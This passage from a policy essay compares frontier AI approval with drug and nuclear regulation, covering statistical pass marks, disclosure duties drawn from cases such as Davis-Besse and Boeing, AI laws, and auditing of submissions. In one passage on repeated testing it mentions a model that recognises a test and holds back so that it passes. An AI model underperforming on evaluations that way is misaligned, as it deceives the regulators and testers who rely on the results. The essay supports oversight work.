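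The authority should therefore set the overall claim and the limit on risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did this in its 1986 safety goals, under which a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. An AI authority could set a similar limit, require a minimum list of tests, and leave the developer to build the rest of the case. The developer could not then skip a listed test because the results might be unfavourable, and it would have to explain in its case why passing the listed tests is enough.

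### How strict the pass mark has to be

Fixing the test stops an applicant from choosing among results, but it can still gamble. Suppose a company knows that its product is bad. If the test sometimes passes bad products by luck, paying for a test is like buying a lottery ticket. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, worked out when the ticket is worth buying. On average, the company gains if

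false-pass rate × value of approval > cost of testing.

The authority can deter applicants with bad proposals by keeping the false-pass rate below the cost of testing divided by the value of approval. Tetenov gives this priority because bad ideas are so easy to produce. Anyone could think up thousands of worthless school reforms, and some would pass a lax test. The authority also can't see how many bad applicants its present standard keeps away, so receiving good applications doesn't prove that it could safely relax the standard.

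Bates and colleagues illustrate this with a $10 million trial that passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to lose $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million. If 20 useless drugs are then tested for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs will be useless, although the test hasn't changed.

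The FDA's standard seems strict enough to deter companies from testing most drugs they believe are ineffective. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) estimates that a company running an average late-stage trial of an ineffective drug would break even if the chance of a false positive were about 15%. Bates and colleagues find that requiring two successful trials deters companies from testing such drugs when approval would be worth $1 billion to $10 billion, but not quite when it would be worth $100 billion.

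AI evaluations are cheaper, and a release can be worth more. These figures are only illustrative:

| | Cost of testing | Value of approval | Break-even false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trial | $50 million | $1 billion | 5% |
| AI evaluation | $5 million | $2 billion | 0.25% |

Even a 0.25% chance of a lucky pass is too high if the developer can try again. Once the developer has built the evaluation, it might pay $50,000 for another run. If the release is worth $2 billion, that run is worth making when its chance of a lucky pass is more than 0.0025%, or 1 in 40,000.

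When tests are cheap to run, the authority can set a strict standard. Suppose an unsafe model succeeds at a dangerous task on 1% of attempts, and the authority refuses approval after a single success. The model has about a 5% chance of passing with 299 attempts, 0.25% with 597, and 0.0025% with only 1,055. But more attempts reduce only the risk that an unsafe model passes by chance. If the testers used weak prompts, or the model recognised the test and held back, all 1,055 attempts could fail for the same reason, and the real false-pass rate might be far higher.

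The authority therefore also needs to make it expensive to apply with an unsafe model. At a false-pass rate of 5%, the AI developer in the table would spend $5 million for a chance worth $100 million. To cancel the gain, a failed application would have to cost it about another $100 million, perhaps through months of delay before it could reapply. If the authority instead fined developers for unsafe models that passed, the fine would have to be much larger, about $3.8 billion if it expected to catch half of those models and the developer kept its earnings.

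Reputation already helps with this. Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug company depends on a stream of future approvals, so it wants the regulator to think well of it. The same should be true of an AI company that releases several models a year, but probably less so of a start-up that depends on a single model.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the theory to applicants who watch the results come in and stop when they like. In one version, the authority keeps a running score of the evidence. The score starts at 1, goes up or down with each result, and on average cannot rise if the product is bad. A bad product has at most a 1 in 400 chance of ever reaching 400, however often the applicant looks. Because $2 billion is 400 times $5 million, a pass mark of 400 would remove the expected profit from bluffing in the AI example.

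The same arithmetic can set the thresholds for a staged release. The authority could allow a limited release worth $100 million at a score of 40, provided that it raised the threshold for the remaining $1.9 billion to 760. The guarantee holds only if every result counts towards the score, because a developer that can secretly start again from 1 gets another chance to reach the threshold each time.

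If a developer can apply separately for medical, legal and classroom use, each application is another chance to pass by luck, so the permitted error rate needs a correction here too. Viviano and colleagues show that the size of the correction depends on costs. No correction is needed when each claim requires its own expensive trial, because the expense is enough of a deterrent, but when one experiment serves for all the claims, the regulator should divide the permitted error rate by the number of claims. Using the costs of real drug trials, they calculate that a 5% limit for one claim should fall to 3.2% for two and 2.6% for three. An AI developer can reuse most of its test set-up, so its limits should be closer to the 2.5% and 1.7% that come from dividing 5% by the number of claims. No such correction is needed when a model must pass every test on a list, because each extra test is another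 chance to fail.

A threshold high enough to stop every bluff may also stop good products, so in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) the authority chooses one by weighing wrong approvals against wrong refusals. Henry and Ottaviani's *Research and the Approval Process* (2019) gives a reason to commit to a standard in advance. Because the applicant pays for the research, the authority is always tempted to ask for more. Applicants foresee this and abandon some promising products early. In their model, if the authority commits at the outset to a somewhat easier standard than it would later want, applicants do more research and both sides benefit.

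This conflicts with Tetenov's advice to be strict, largely because the two theories make different assumptions about what the applicant knows. Tetenov assumes the applicant knows whether its product is good, while Henry and Ottaviani assume it starts out knowing no more than the authority. AI developers are probably somewhere in between, though cheap private testing moves them closer to Tetenov's applicant. Henry and Ottaviani also find that when research or delay is costly enough, society can do better if the company decides when to apply and the authority can only accept or reject the application. AI tests cost less than drug trials, but delay is expensive when a model may be outdated within months, so this result doesn't clearly favour either side of the debate over AI approval.

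### Where AI fits this badly

All of this assumes that the regulator can say what product it is testing and what harm it is testing for. Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell doubt that regulators can yet do either for frontier AI.

A drug stays the same molecule after approval, but developers and their customers keep changing AI models by training them further or connecting them to new tools. If approval covers only the exact version tested, every small fix needs a new application, but if it covers the whole product line, it includes versions that nobody tested. Evidence is also harder to pool. Thousands of patients take the same pill, but an incident with one version of a model may reveal little about the next.

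A regulator could approve a specific version of a model, with its tools and safeguards, for stated uses, and list the changes that would void the approval. Under the Chinese standard, providers are to repeat their in-house assessment after "important" updates, which leaves much of the judgement to them. A more precise list could work while the model stays on the developer's servers. But once the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which anyone can use to run a copy), other people can change the model without asking anyone.

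Harms that nobody can yet specify are a deeper problem. Drug reviewers know that many medicines damage the liver, and how to measure that damage. Carpenter and Ezell argue that AI regulators may be unable to put probabilities on the harms they can name, and that there may be others they have not imagined. They compare red-teaming to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A safety case has the same gap because it covers only the hazards it lists. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

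The authority can't plan a test for a danger that nobody has thought of, but the plan could say who will explore the model for such dangers, for how long and with what access, and how serious a discovery must be to stop the approval. It would also need an exception like the one in the FDA's protocol agreements, so that a new danger could reopen what the authority and the developer had settled. The developer would have less certainty, a drawback that Henry and Ottaviani warn about, but a promise to ignore new dangers would be worse.

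Leaving the hard questions until after approval has a poor record. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

Carpenter and Ezell judge that the greatest obstacles to approval for AI are the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and restrictions, and the lack of the large samples and well-defined risks that drug regulators work with. A legislature can fund enforcement, but it can't create a good measure of catastrophic risk by passing a law. They don't rule out approval, however. American drug law took from 1906 to 1962 to progress from policing labels to requiring proof that a drug works, and the science of testing improved during that time. They suggest that AI regulators could learn what to measure from lighter rules, such as registration and incident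 reporting. They concede that this gradual approach could fail if the first severe harm is hard to recover from.

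## Legal duties to submit complete and accurate evidence

An agreed test plan protects the authority only if the developer also has a legal duty to report every result, including the bad ones.

Whoever drafts such a duty must decide whether it covers omissions as well as false statements, and which information is material, meaning that it could affect the authority's review or decision. They must also decide whether an honest mistake is a breach, whether the duty continues after approval, who signs, and what the penalty is. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been working out answers since the 1970s.

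### When silence counts as a false statement

Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC revoke a licence for "any material false statement" in an application. The plain meaning of that phrase covers lies and perhaps mistakes, but not omissions. The NRC interpreted it much more broadly in a case about a geological fault.

When the Virginia Electric and Power Company sought construction permits for four reactors at North Anna, Virginia, it did not present evidence of suspected geological faulting at the hearings, and it did not hand over reports by its own geology consultant. Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975) records that a licensing board found 12 false statements, made between 1968 and 1973, and imposed $60,000 in fines, the harshest penalty in the board's 13-year history. Appeals within the nuclear regulator reduced the findings to seven false statements and the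 fines to $32,500.

In *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), the Fourth Circuit upheld fines against the company for material false statements, even though everyone agreed that the company had believed its statements were true. The court accepted that silence on a major licensing issue can be a material false statement, and that a company can be liable without knowing that it was wrong. It also accepted the NRC's test of materiality, under which information is material if a reasonable member of the agency's staff should consider it in doing the job.

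In a related case, the agency's appeal board ruled that the site was stable and the plant could operate there safely despite the fault. If "material" had meant "would have changed the decision", the company could have argued that it had left out nothing important. The wider test lets the agency judge for itself whether a fault is harmless. The same test would stop an AI developer from withholding a failed run because its engineers had decided it was a glitch.

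The NRC cleared the company of 12 other charges. Two of these concerned a consultant's opinion, and the company was not liable for it because it was sincere and rested on adequate investigation. AI submissions will contain many such judgements, for example that a low score reflects a model's lack of ability rather than weak prompting. A developer should not be liable for a mistaken judgement if it investigated adequately and disclosed any contrary results.

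### Separating mistakes from lies

After the ruling, the NRC was applying the term "material false statement" to innocent errors, although most people take it to mean a lie. Companies afraid of the label had a reason to volunteer less information, so in 1987 the NRC wrote the duty into a separate rule that does not use the phrase.

The NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), usually cited as 10 CFR 50.9, requires everything that applicants and licence holders give the agency, and every record they must keep, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". They can breach this rule without intending to.

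Intent affects the penalty instead. According to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (1987), a memorandum with the commissioners' edits to the draft rule, the agency would keep the old label for egregious cases, such as a written statement the company knew was false. Under the enforcement policy, the agency grades other failures by how careful the company was and what it would have done had it known the truth. A failure is more serious if the truth would probably have led to a formal order than if it would have led only to another inspection. If a company promptly corrects an error before the NRC relies on the information or questions it, the agency generally takes no action.

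The duty continues after the licence is granted. A company must tell the NRC within two working days of identifying information with a significant implication for public health and safety. It breaks this part of the rule only if it recognised the significance and did not report it. That limits the paperwork but gives a company a reason not to examine bad news too closely. The NRC responded to this concern by saying that it could look for objective signs that a company had recognised a problem.

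### Deadlines, officers and suppliers

eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977), a separate set of rules known as Part 21, makes it harder for a company to leave a problem unexamined. After discovering a possible safety defect, the company has 60 days to work out whether it is serious or send the NRC an interim report. Staff then have five working days to tell a director or responsible officer, who has two days to notify the agency.

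Those limits add up to nearly ten weeks. The rule also requires companies to finish the evaluation as soon as practicable, but an AI developer that used all of that time could release a model and replace it before the authority heard about the defect. An AI version of the rule would need limits measured in days.

Part 21 places the duty to notify on individuals. Any director or responsible officer who receives information reasonably indicating a defect must make sure that the NRC knows. Those who knowingly fail to do so can face a civil penalty, and wilful violations can be crimes. Making individuals responsible seems sensible in a large company, where each person might otherwise assume that someone else has told the regulator.

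Part 21 also covers suppliers, including firms that provide safety-related design, testing or consulting. The completeness rule is narrower, and the NRC's *Requirement To Submit Complete and Accurate Information* describes a petition to extend it to vendors and contractors, whom the 1987 rule had not discussed. The agency agreed that the idea deserved a rulemaking but gave it low priority and eventually dropped it. RadWaste Monitor reports that staff had found only one case of safety-significant bad information that an earlier rule had not addressed. AI developers outsource much of their testing and data work, so an AI rule should probably cover contractors from the start.

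### How misleading letters delayed an inspection at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is a nuclear plant in Ohio whose control rods pass through 69 nozzles in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Its cooling water contains boric acid, which leaves a crust on the lid when it leaks and can eat through the steel. In August 2001, after a similar plant found dangerous cracks around its nozzles, the NRC told high-risk plants to inspect theirs by 31 December or justify waiting. The operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, wanted to wait until a spring refuelling shutdown because stopping earlier would be expensive.

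FirstEnergy's engineers knew they had never seen the whole lid. After the 1996 inspection, the engineer in charge estimated he had been able to check 50% to 60% of it. In 2000, deposits kept the camera out of five of the 18 inspection holes. Even so, the first draft of the company's reply put the share of nozzles inspected that year at 95%. According to a federal appeals court opinion attached to a filing by the NRC (2010), a colleague questioned the figure and the draft's author replaced it with "majority". When someone asked what "majority" meant, he put it at 90%.

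The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005) later compared the letters that FirstEnergy sent with the company's own records.

| What FirstEnergy told the NRC | What its records showed |
|---|---|
| The narrow gap above the lid did not impede a proper visual inspection | Reports from 1994 and 1996 described limited ability to inspect the top of the lid |
| It listed no obstacles to inspection, although the NRC had asked for them | Heavy deposits had blocked access in 1998 and 2000 |
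| Inspectors detected no visible evidence of nozzle leakage | Deposits had stopped them from seeing all the nozzles |
| Workers cleaned the lid in 1996 | A 1998 report noted old deposits still on it |

Several of these statements misled mainly by what they left out. Inspectors may well have found no leaks at the nozzles they could see. The duty to be complete left no room to argue about that sentence, but a law against false statements alone would have.

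The NRC relied on the letters and let the plant run until 16 February 2002, about seven weeks past the deadline. The inspection then found five cracked nozzles and a football-sized cavity in the lid. Acid had eaten through the carbon steel, leaving a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the cooling water. The NRC said it would have shut the plant down immediately if it had known about the leak.

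The regulator proposed a fine of $5.45 million, of which $5 million was for running the reactor with the leak and $120,000, the legal maximum for a single violation, was for the misleading letters. In the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), prosecutors announced an agreement to defer criminal charges, with a penalty that reflected the revenue the company had gained from the delay. The Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) adds that FirstEnergy spent about $605 million on repairs, modifications and replacement power. Compared with these sums, a $120,000 fine would do little to deter a company from misleading its regulator.

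FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company's *Response to NRC Bulletin 2001-01* shows that a vice president certified the first letter. However, the three people indicted were two former employees and a contractor who had worked on the letters. Juries convicted both employees and acquitted the contractor. One of the employees, the engineering manager David Geisen, received four months of home confinement and three years of probation, according to the Justice Department's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008).

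The NRC had also taken its own enforcement action against Geisen, but one of its licensing boards set the order aside (NRC, 2009). The commissioners upheld the board's decision in August 2010, six weeks after the appeals court had upheld Geisen's conviction (NRC, 2010). They then asked staff to review, among other things, how much knowledge the agency must prove in cases of deliberate misconduct (NRC, *Staff Requirements*). A court and a regulator disagreed about one engineer after years of investigation, so a duty that depends on proving intent will be slow and uncertain to enforce. This is a good reason to make the company liable without proof of intent.

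### The drug industry and the threat to stop reviewing

Drug applicants must submit more from the outset. FDA regulations require an application to include relevant safety and effectiveness data that the company has received from any source, including unpublished papers, foreign sales experience and studies of other uses. The company must update the safety data while the FDA reviews the application. After approval, it has 15 days to report a serious and unexpected side effect. These duties help explain why the FDA had the results of the failed antidepressant trials that doctors never saw, as does the fact that the agency sees trial protocols in advance.

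The FDA can withdraw approval if an application contains an untrue statement of a material fact. In the late 1980s, investigators found that generic drug companies had made illegal payments to FDA staff and falsified data. The maker of a generic drug has to show that its copy delivers the same amount of medicine into the blood as the original, and one firm, Vitarine, had passed a test by submitting the brand-name drug in place of its own. The scandal raised the question of what to do about a dishonest company's other applications.

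The FDA responded in 1991 with what it now calls the Application Integrity Policy. If a company's conduct raises significant questions about whether its data are reliable, the agency can stop the scientific review of the company's pending applications. To restart the reviews, the company must identify the people involved, carry out a credible audit (usually with outside help), and correct or withdraw the affected applications.

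In 2009 the FDA applied the policy to applications that relied on data from an Indian factory owned by the generic drug manufacturer Ranbaxy. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2013 and agreed to pay $500 million.

The policy deters companies because the FDA can apply it without first winning a trial, and delay costs a company more when more of its products are waiting. An AI authority could likewise suspend its review of all a developer's pending models after finding that the developer had hidden results about one. It might hesitate if millions of people were waiting for the next model, so the law should specify when suspension is the normal response. The voluntary federal arrangement of December 2026 includes no required review to suspend.

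### Boeing and the officials who were not told

The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which could automatically push the plane's nose down. Boeing initially told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that MCAS would operate only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. Engineers later extended it to low speeds, including those just after take-off.

A group within the FAA decided how much training pilots would need. Boeing wanted the group to accept a short computer course. Simulator training would cost airlines more, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if simulator training proved necessary. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had learned of the low-speed change to MCAS in 2016 and concealed it from the group. The FAA's report on training therefore did not mention MCAS,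 and neither did the manuals that airlines gave their pilots. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

The $2.5 billion settlement was mostly compensation for airlines and included a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. A jury acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged.

Other Boeing employees had told the FAA officials assessing the aircraft's design about the wider use of MCAS, but the officials deciding on training did not know. A developer might similarly tell an authority's cybersecurity team about a model's new ability while the team reviewing biological risks relies on older results. Corrections need to reach the officials who are using the outdated information.

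### What AI law already requires

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU AI Act covers negligence as well as intent. National authorities, which enforce other parts of the Act, can impose a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for false answers. Officials still have to ask for the right evidence, because a provider that fully answers a narrow request need not volunteer a test that the request did not cover. Providers of the most capable models must, however, report serious incidents without being asked.

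California's SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.05% of the value of the $2 billion release used as an illustration earlier.

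According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the laws in New York and Illinois closely follow California's but allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Both require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. Illinois also requires outside audits.

| | US nuclear rules | US drug rules | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
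|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are omissions covered? | Yes | Yes | Yes, in answers to requests | Mainly if they make a statement misleading |
| Is intent needed? | No | Not for withdrawing approval | Intent or negligence | No, but reasonable good-faith statements are exempt |
| What continues after approval or release? | Notice within two working days | Reports of serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days | Reports of serious incidents | Incident reports, normally within 15 days |
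| What is the main threat? | Fines or loss of licence | Loss of approval or suspended reviews | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Fines up to $1 million per violation |

A developer that lies to federal testers also risks prosecution under the general law against false statements to the government, which prosecutors used in the Davis-Besse case. That law requires a knowing and wilful falsehood, and courts generally treat silence as a crime under it only if the person had a legal duty to disclose. A voluntary review does not by itself create that duty, so a developer could probably leave its worst test results out of the 30-day federal review without breaking federal law, as long as it said nothing untrue.

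### Changes that developers do not point out

California and the EU both use a developer's published safety framework as a standard for judging its conduct. The developer can revise that framework, so the authority also needs to know what changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often companies disclose these changes. The study traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of frontier developers' frameworks and compared the changes with the companies' announcements and changelogs.

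For eight of the revisions, the company published some account of what was new. Those revisions contained 392 material changes, meaning changes to a commitment's scope, trigger, strength or consequences, to who must act, or to what the company discloses. Of these, 118 (30%) did not appear in the accounts at all. Another 134 appeared only vaguely, for example as part of a general remark that a group of requirements had changed. Under the stricter definition of a silent change, which counts both groups, 64% of the changes were silent.

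Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies made 70% of these changes silently, under the strict definition, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For instance, when Google DeepMind revised its threshold for AI-accelerated research, it deleted the example of a doubling in the rate of progress but described the capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement.

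The exact percentages are uncertain. Zhu was the only human coder, and the others were versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. The coders often disagreed about whether a change had been announced fully or only vaguely. The finding that companies announced weakenings less fully than strengthenings is more reliable, since it held in seven of the eight revisions. It does not prove that the companies meant to hide anything, because each new framework was public and anyone could compare it with the old one. Staff who write announcements may simply be keener to describe what they have added.

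Current law does little about silent changes to a developer's framework. California requires the developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the EU's code of practice asks for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A general explanation can satisfy either requirement without identifying each altered commitment. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy would provide much of this information with little effort. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for its largest, in which 58 of 86 material changes were silent under the strict definition.

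### Why staff need a way to speak

A disclosure duty is hard to enforce when only the company's staff know which tests it dropped and which warnings it ignored. The case against Ranbaxy relied heavily on a former employee, Dinesh Thakur, who told American officials about fabricated data and later received about $48 million from the settlement. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, a colleague's doubts about the 95% figure stayed inside the company, and the NRC learned of them only after the damage.

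California protects employees who work on catastrophic risk when they report serious dangers or breaches of SB 53 to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that California and Illinois also require developers to tell these employees about their rights and give them an anonymous way to report internally. A bipartisan federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would ban retaliation but includes neither requirement.

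A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge these cases. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was part of his job. The three also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

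The public record doesn't show who is right. A company has good reason to protect security details and customer data, and a researcher who finds a gap in the evidence has good reason to tell the people checking it. The law could reduce such conflicts by letting staff disclose safety information to approved outside evaluators as well as to the authority, under agreed rules for handling secrets. California's list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators such as METR.

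### A model duty for an AI submission

A duty that draws on these cases might read as follows.

1. The applicant must give the authority information that is complete and accurate in all material respects. Leaving out material information is a breach, whether or not the applicant meant to mislead.
2. Information is material if a competent reviewer would want to consider it, even if it would not have changed the decision.
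3. The applicant must submit an index of the records below, keep the full records for ten years, and produce any of them within two working days of a request:
   - every run of a safety test, including runs that failed, crashed or stopped early
   - every test set-up that the applicant tried and discarded, with its results and the reason for dropping it
   - training incidents, such as a mistaken reward or penalty, an unexplained change in behaviour, or test questions in the training data
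   - every difference between the versions tested and the version for release, including tools, filters and reasoning time
   - a marked-up copy of any changes to the safety framework
   - written objections by staff or contractors to a safety claim
4. A covering statement of at most ten pages must set out the evidence that counts most heavily against approval.
5. The applicant must assess a possible safety problem within ten days or send an interim report. It must disclose new material information within two working days of finding it, to the officials who relied on the old information. Both duties continue for as long as anyone can use the model through the applicant.
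6. The chief executive must sign for the whole submission, and the head of each testing team for that team's part. Contractors owe the same duty for the evidence they supply.
7. A prompt correction, made before the authority relies on the error, will normally bring no penalty. For other breaches, the penalty rises with the degree of fault and the likely effect on the decision. If a breach casts doubt on the applicant's other evidence, the authority must suspend its other reviews until an outside audit is complete, unless it publishes reasons for not doing so.

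Under the third clause, a developer that tried eight set-ups would have to list all eight, and a company in Google's position would have to report the penalty it accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The sixth clause requires team leaders to sign because a chief executive can't personally check thousands of test runs. The clause could frighten junior staff if prosecutors charged signatories for honest mistakes, so criminal charges should still require proof that the signatory knew the statement was false or deliberately avoided finding out.

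The duty would still depend on the developer recording its tests honestly, so the authority would need to inspect the logs as well as the index.

### The objection that broad duties produce a flood of paper

In 1987, commenters warned that cautious companies would "flood" the NRC with information because they would not know what counted as significant. Another predicted a "compliance nightmare" if every internal file had to be complete. The NRC replied that companies had to volunteer new information only on matters they had themselves recognised as significant, so they did not have to guess what the agency might think. It also said that the standard for internal files covered only records that companies already had to keep accurately.

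That reply works less well for the initial submission, where the main danger is that the applicant chooses what seems significant. An index would make most of the volume manageable. Suppose a developer tries eight set-ups of a hacking test, each with 200 attempts on each of 40 networks. No reviewer could read the transcripts of all 64,000 runs. But the developer's computers can log the runs automatically, and a reviewer can start with eight lines of totals, compare them with the covering statement and ask for the transcripts of runs that look odd. The page limit on the covering statement also makes it harder to bury a bad result in an appendix.

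Defensive lawyering is harder to prevent. Lawyers may rewrite plain findings until they contain very little information, or advise engineers to discuss problems by phone instead of in writing. Protecting honest opinions and prompt corrections should help, as should limiting the duty to test records and formal objections so that it doesn't cover every casual message. Some candour would probably still be lost. Nuclear regulators appear to think the duty is worth that loss, since they kept almost the same wording in their newer reactor rules, as eCFR's *Completeness and accuracy of information* shows.

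## Checking the developer's data and calculations

A legal duty to tell the truth deters few people if nobody is likely to check. A reviewer can test many of an applicant's claims from the submitted file alone, before anyone runs the product. These checks take anywhere from minutes to months, so an authority would normally apply the quick ones to every submission and save the slower ones for the claims on which its decision depends.

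### Impossible numbers and narrow questions

A reviewer can start by checking whether the reported numbers are possible. If a developer gave a model 200 harmful prompts, once each, each answer changes the refusal rate by half a percentage point, so a reported rate of 94.3% must be wrong. Nick Brown and James Heathers proposed this kind of check for psychology in 2016. Of the 71 published articles they could test, about half contained at least one average that was impossible for the stated number of participants. Most such errors are probably careless rather than dishonest, but a reviewer can use them to decide what to examine first.

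A regulator can also check dates and totals for contradictions. A model version can't have been tested before it existed, and 40 tasks with 200 attempts each should produce 8,000 transcripts. A program can run these checks on a whole file in minutes, but they won't detect false figures that are consistent with each other.

The reviewer can send the applicant written questions about anything that remains unclear. This takes the authority little effort, and the applicant's duty to be complete and accurate also covers its answers. Narrow questions work best. For example, instead of asking for a description of the grading process, which invites general reassurance, the reviewer could ask how many grades changed when staff regraded transcripts by hand. The answer would be short, and the authority could check it later.

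### Re-analysing patient data

The FDA can check more because it receives the data behind the company's summaries. For each main trial, the company sends electronic records of individual patients and the tables its statisticians derived from them. A reviewer can trace an average in the company's report back to particular patients, rerun the analysis, and see whether the result holds under a different assumption. For instance, the reviewer might count patients who dropped out as treatment failures, or leave out a hospital with unusually good results.

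Sometimes even these records are not enough, because someone has already used judgement to turn each patient's history into a row of data. In 2010 the FDA reviewer Thomas Marciniak examined the original case report forms from the main heart-safety trial of rosiglitazone (Avandia), a diabetes drug. He found at least a dozen patients taking the drug whose serious heart problems the trial had not counted. The FDA restricted the drug that year, largely because of other studies. Researchers at Duke University then independently reassessed the trial's records and reached much the same result as the original trial. The FDA lifted most of the restrictions in 2013. Marciniak was right to look at the forms, but a regulator's re-analysis also involves judgement and can need a second opinion.

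European medicines regulators have mostly worked without usable patient data. Companies applying to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) submit summaries, or individual patients' data as PDF listings that are hard to analyse, according to the agency's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*. Rueckbeil (2024), in *Clinical trials raw data pilot*, notes that the agency's medicines committee can request the data in a usable form but does not receive it that way by default.

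In 2022 the agency began a pilot in which companies volunteer the data. EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* covers the first five applications. In a survey of participants, 83% saw some added value for assessing medicines, and 93% saw value for choosing which trial sites to inspect. Reviewers could answer some questions themselves instead of sending them to the company. The data helped most with complicated applications and with drugs whose benefits and risks were closely balanced. The survey recorded participants' opinions, so it is weak evidence that raw data lead to better decisions. It also revealed a shortage of qualified staff, especially statistical programmers.

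The agency now intends to make submission of these data systematic between 2026 and 2028, according to EMA's *Data and AI in medicines regulation* (2026). Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026) reports that Parliament approved an accompanying reform of European medicines law on 25 November. The new regulation expressly permits the agency to use personal health data from trials in its decisions, according to Ropes & Gray's *Unpacking the EU Pharma Package* (2026). But it will apply only 24 months after it enters into force, so no earlier than the end of 2028. An AI authority could avoid such a long transition by requiring data in a usable format from the first submission.

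### Visiting the trial sites

Re-analysis may not reveal that a doctor invented a patient, so the FDA also sends inspectors to hospitals and clinics. *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Seife, 2015) describes a typical visit. Over several days, inspectors check that the doctors followed the trial's protocol and that patients consented. They may also compare a doctor's notes in the hospital records with the data that the company received. The comparison is useful because the hospital keeps its notes to treat patients rather than to win approval for a drug.

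The FDA visits few clinical trial sites, reaching about 1% of them in fiscal years 2000 to 2005 by one federal estimate. The share can be higher for important trials but is still small. Medical Xpress' *Investigation raises concerns about poor FDA oversight of clinical trials* (2022) summarises an investigation by the journalist Maryanne Demasi for the medical journal *The BMJ*. Inspectors visited nine of the 153 sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial (6%) before the FDA licensed the vaccine. They visited ten of 99 sites for Moderna's vaccine (10%) and five of 73 for the antiviral drug remdesivir (7%). A whistleblower, Brook Jackson, had complained to the FDA about misconduct at three of the Pfizer sites, but none of the three was among the nine inspected.

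If four of a trial's 153 sites had serious problems, inspectors who visited nine sites at random would miss all four 78% of the time. The FDA improves on those odds by choosing sites according to risk. One of its offices selects the sites and summarises the inspectors' findings for the officials deciding on the application. The European pilot suggests that patient data make the choice easier, because a site with oddly uniform results or very few side effects stands out.

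The FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* lists 609 inspections of the doctors who run trials at individual sites. The agency considered 484 satisfactory. In 110 (18%), it left the doctors to correct problems voluntarily, and in 15 (2.5%), it judged the problems serious enough for official action. Common faults included departures from the protocol, poor records and unreported side effects.

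The small share of serious findings may partly reflect lenient classification. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, interviewed 15 of the FDA's roughly 100 inspectors for *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024). The inspectors were frustrated that problems such as failure to follow a protocol did not lead to more serious classifications. GAO also found that the rules for a common type of generic drug study did not require keeping records or following the protocol, which limited what inspectors could cite. An AI authority would have the same problem if the law let developers choose which logs to keep.

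Scientists who rely on a trial may never learn that an inspection found serious problems with it. Seife searched FDA documents from 1998 to 2013 and found 57 published trials in which an inspection had uncovered significant violations. In 22 of them, the FDA had cited researchers for falsifying or submitting false information. Only three of the 78 journal articles from these trials mentioned the problems. The FDA had finished its inspection at least six months before 59 of the articles were published.

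One of these trials tested rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. Inspectors found serious problems at eight of the 16 sites they visited, and the FDA judged the whole study unreliable, but the article reporting its results did not mention this. In a trial of a similar drug, apixaban, a site in China had apparently altered patient records. Without that site's patients, the trial no longer showed a statistically significant reduction in deaths. The agency needed both kinds of check because inspectors found the alterations, but only a re-analysis could show how much the result depended on them.

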